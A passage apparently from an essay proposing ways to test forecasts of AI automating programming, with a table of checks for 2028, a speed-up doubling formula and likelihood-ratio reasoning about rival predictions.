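| Mid-2028 | Of iOS apps released in early 2026, no more have reached 1,000 ratings after two years than of those released in early 2024 | Lag as the explanation for flat use |
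| End of 2028 | Companies that use agents heavily spend no less on bought software, and earn no more per employee, than similar companies | Hidden output inside companies |

The threshold for the trial comes from the AI Futures Project's own August model. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

speed-up = 1 + (s − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where s is the speed-up today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median values were a speed-up of 2 times in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. Those imply 5 times by June 2027 and, by May 2028, the 20 times at which he thought AI could replace human programmers. His overall forecast, which also drew on other methods, put the median date for that earlier, in November 2027. The speed-ups are for programmers at leading AI companies, so the trial should ideally take place there.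 A result below 2 times would mean that the trend was wrong or that its starting point was. A trial that keen users refuse to join wouldn't settle anything.

The row on human researchers is less decisive than it looks. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Compared with a rival view that this is nearly impossible, its absence on 1 January 2028 would have a likelihood ratio of 0.35 to 0.65. That would count against their forecast but be far from refuting it. Its arrival would be much stronger evidence against the rival view. If people holding that view had given it a 2% chance, its arrival would multiply the odds against them by about 18 to 33.

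Benchmarks alone probably can't show which forecast is right. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their latest capability update that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure", and proponents of every view except outright scepticism now expect scores on checkable tasks to keep rising. They disagree much more about how the 100 logged attempts would turn out. An AI company could start those attempts now, publish the logs whatever the outcome, and have the first results before the end of 2027.
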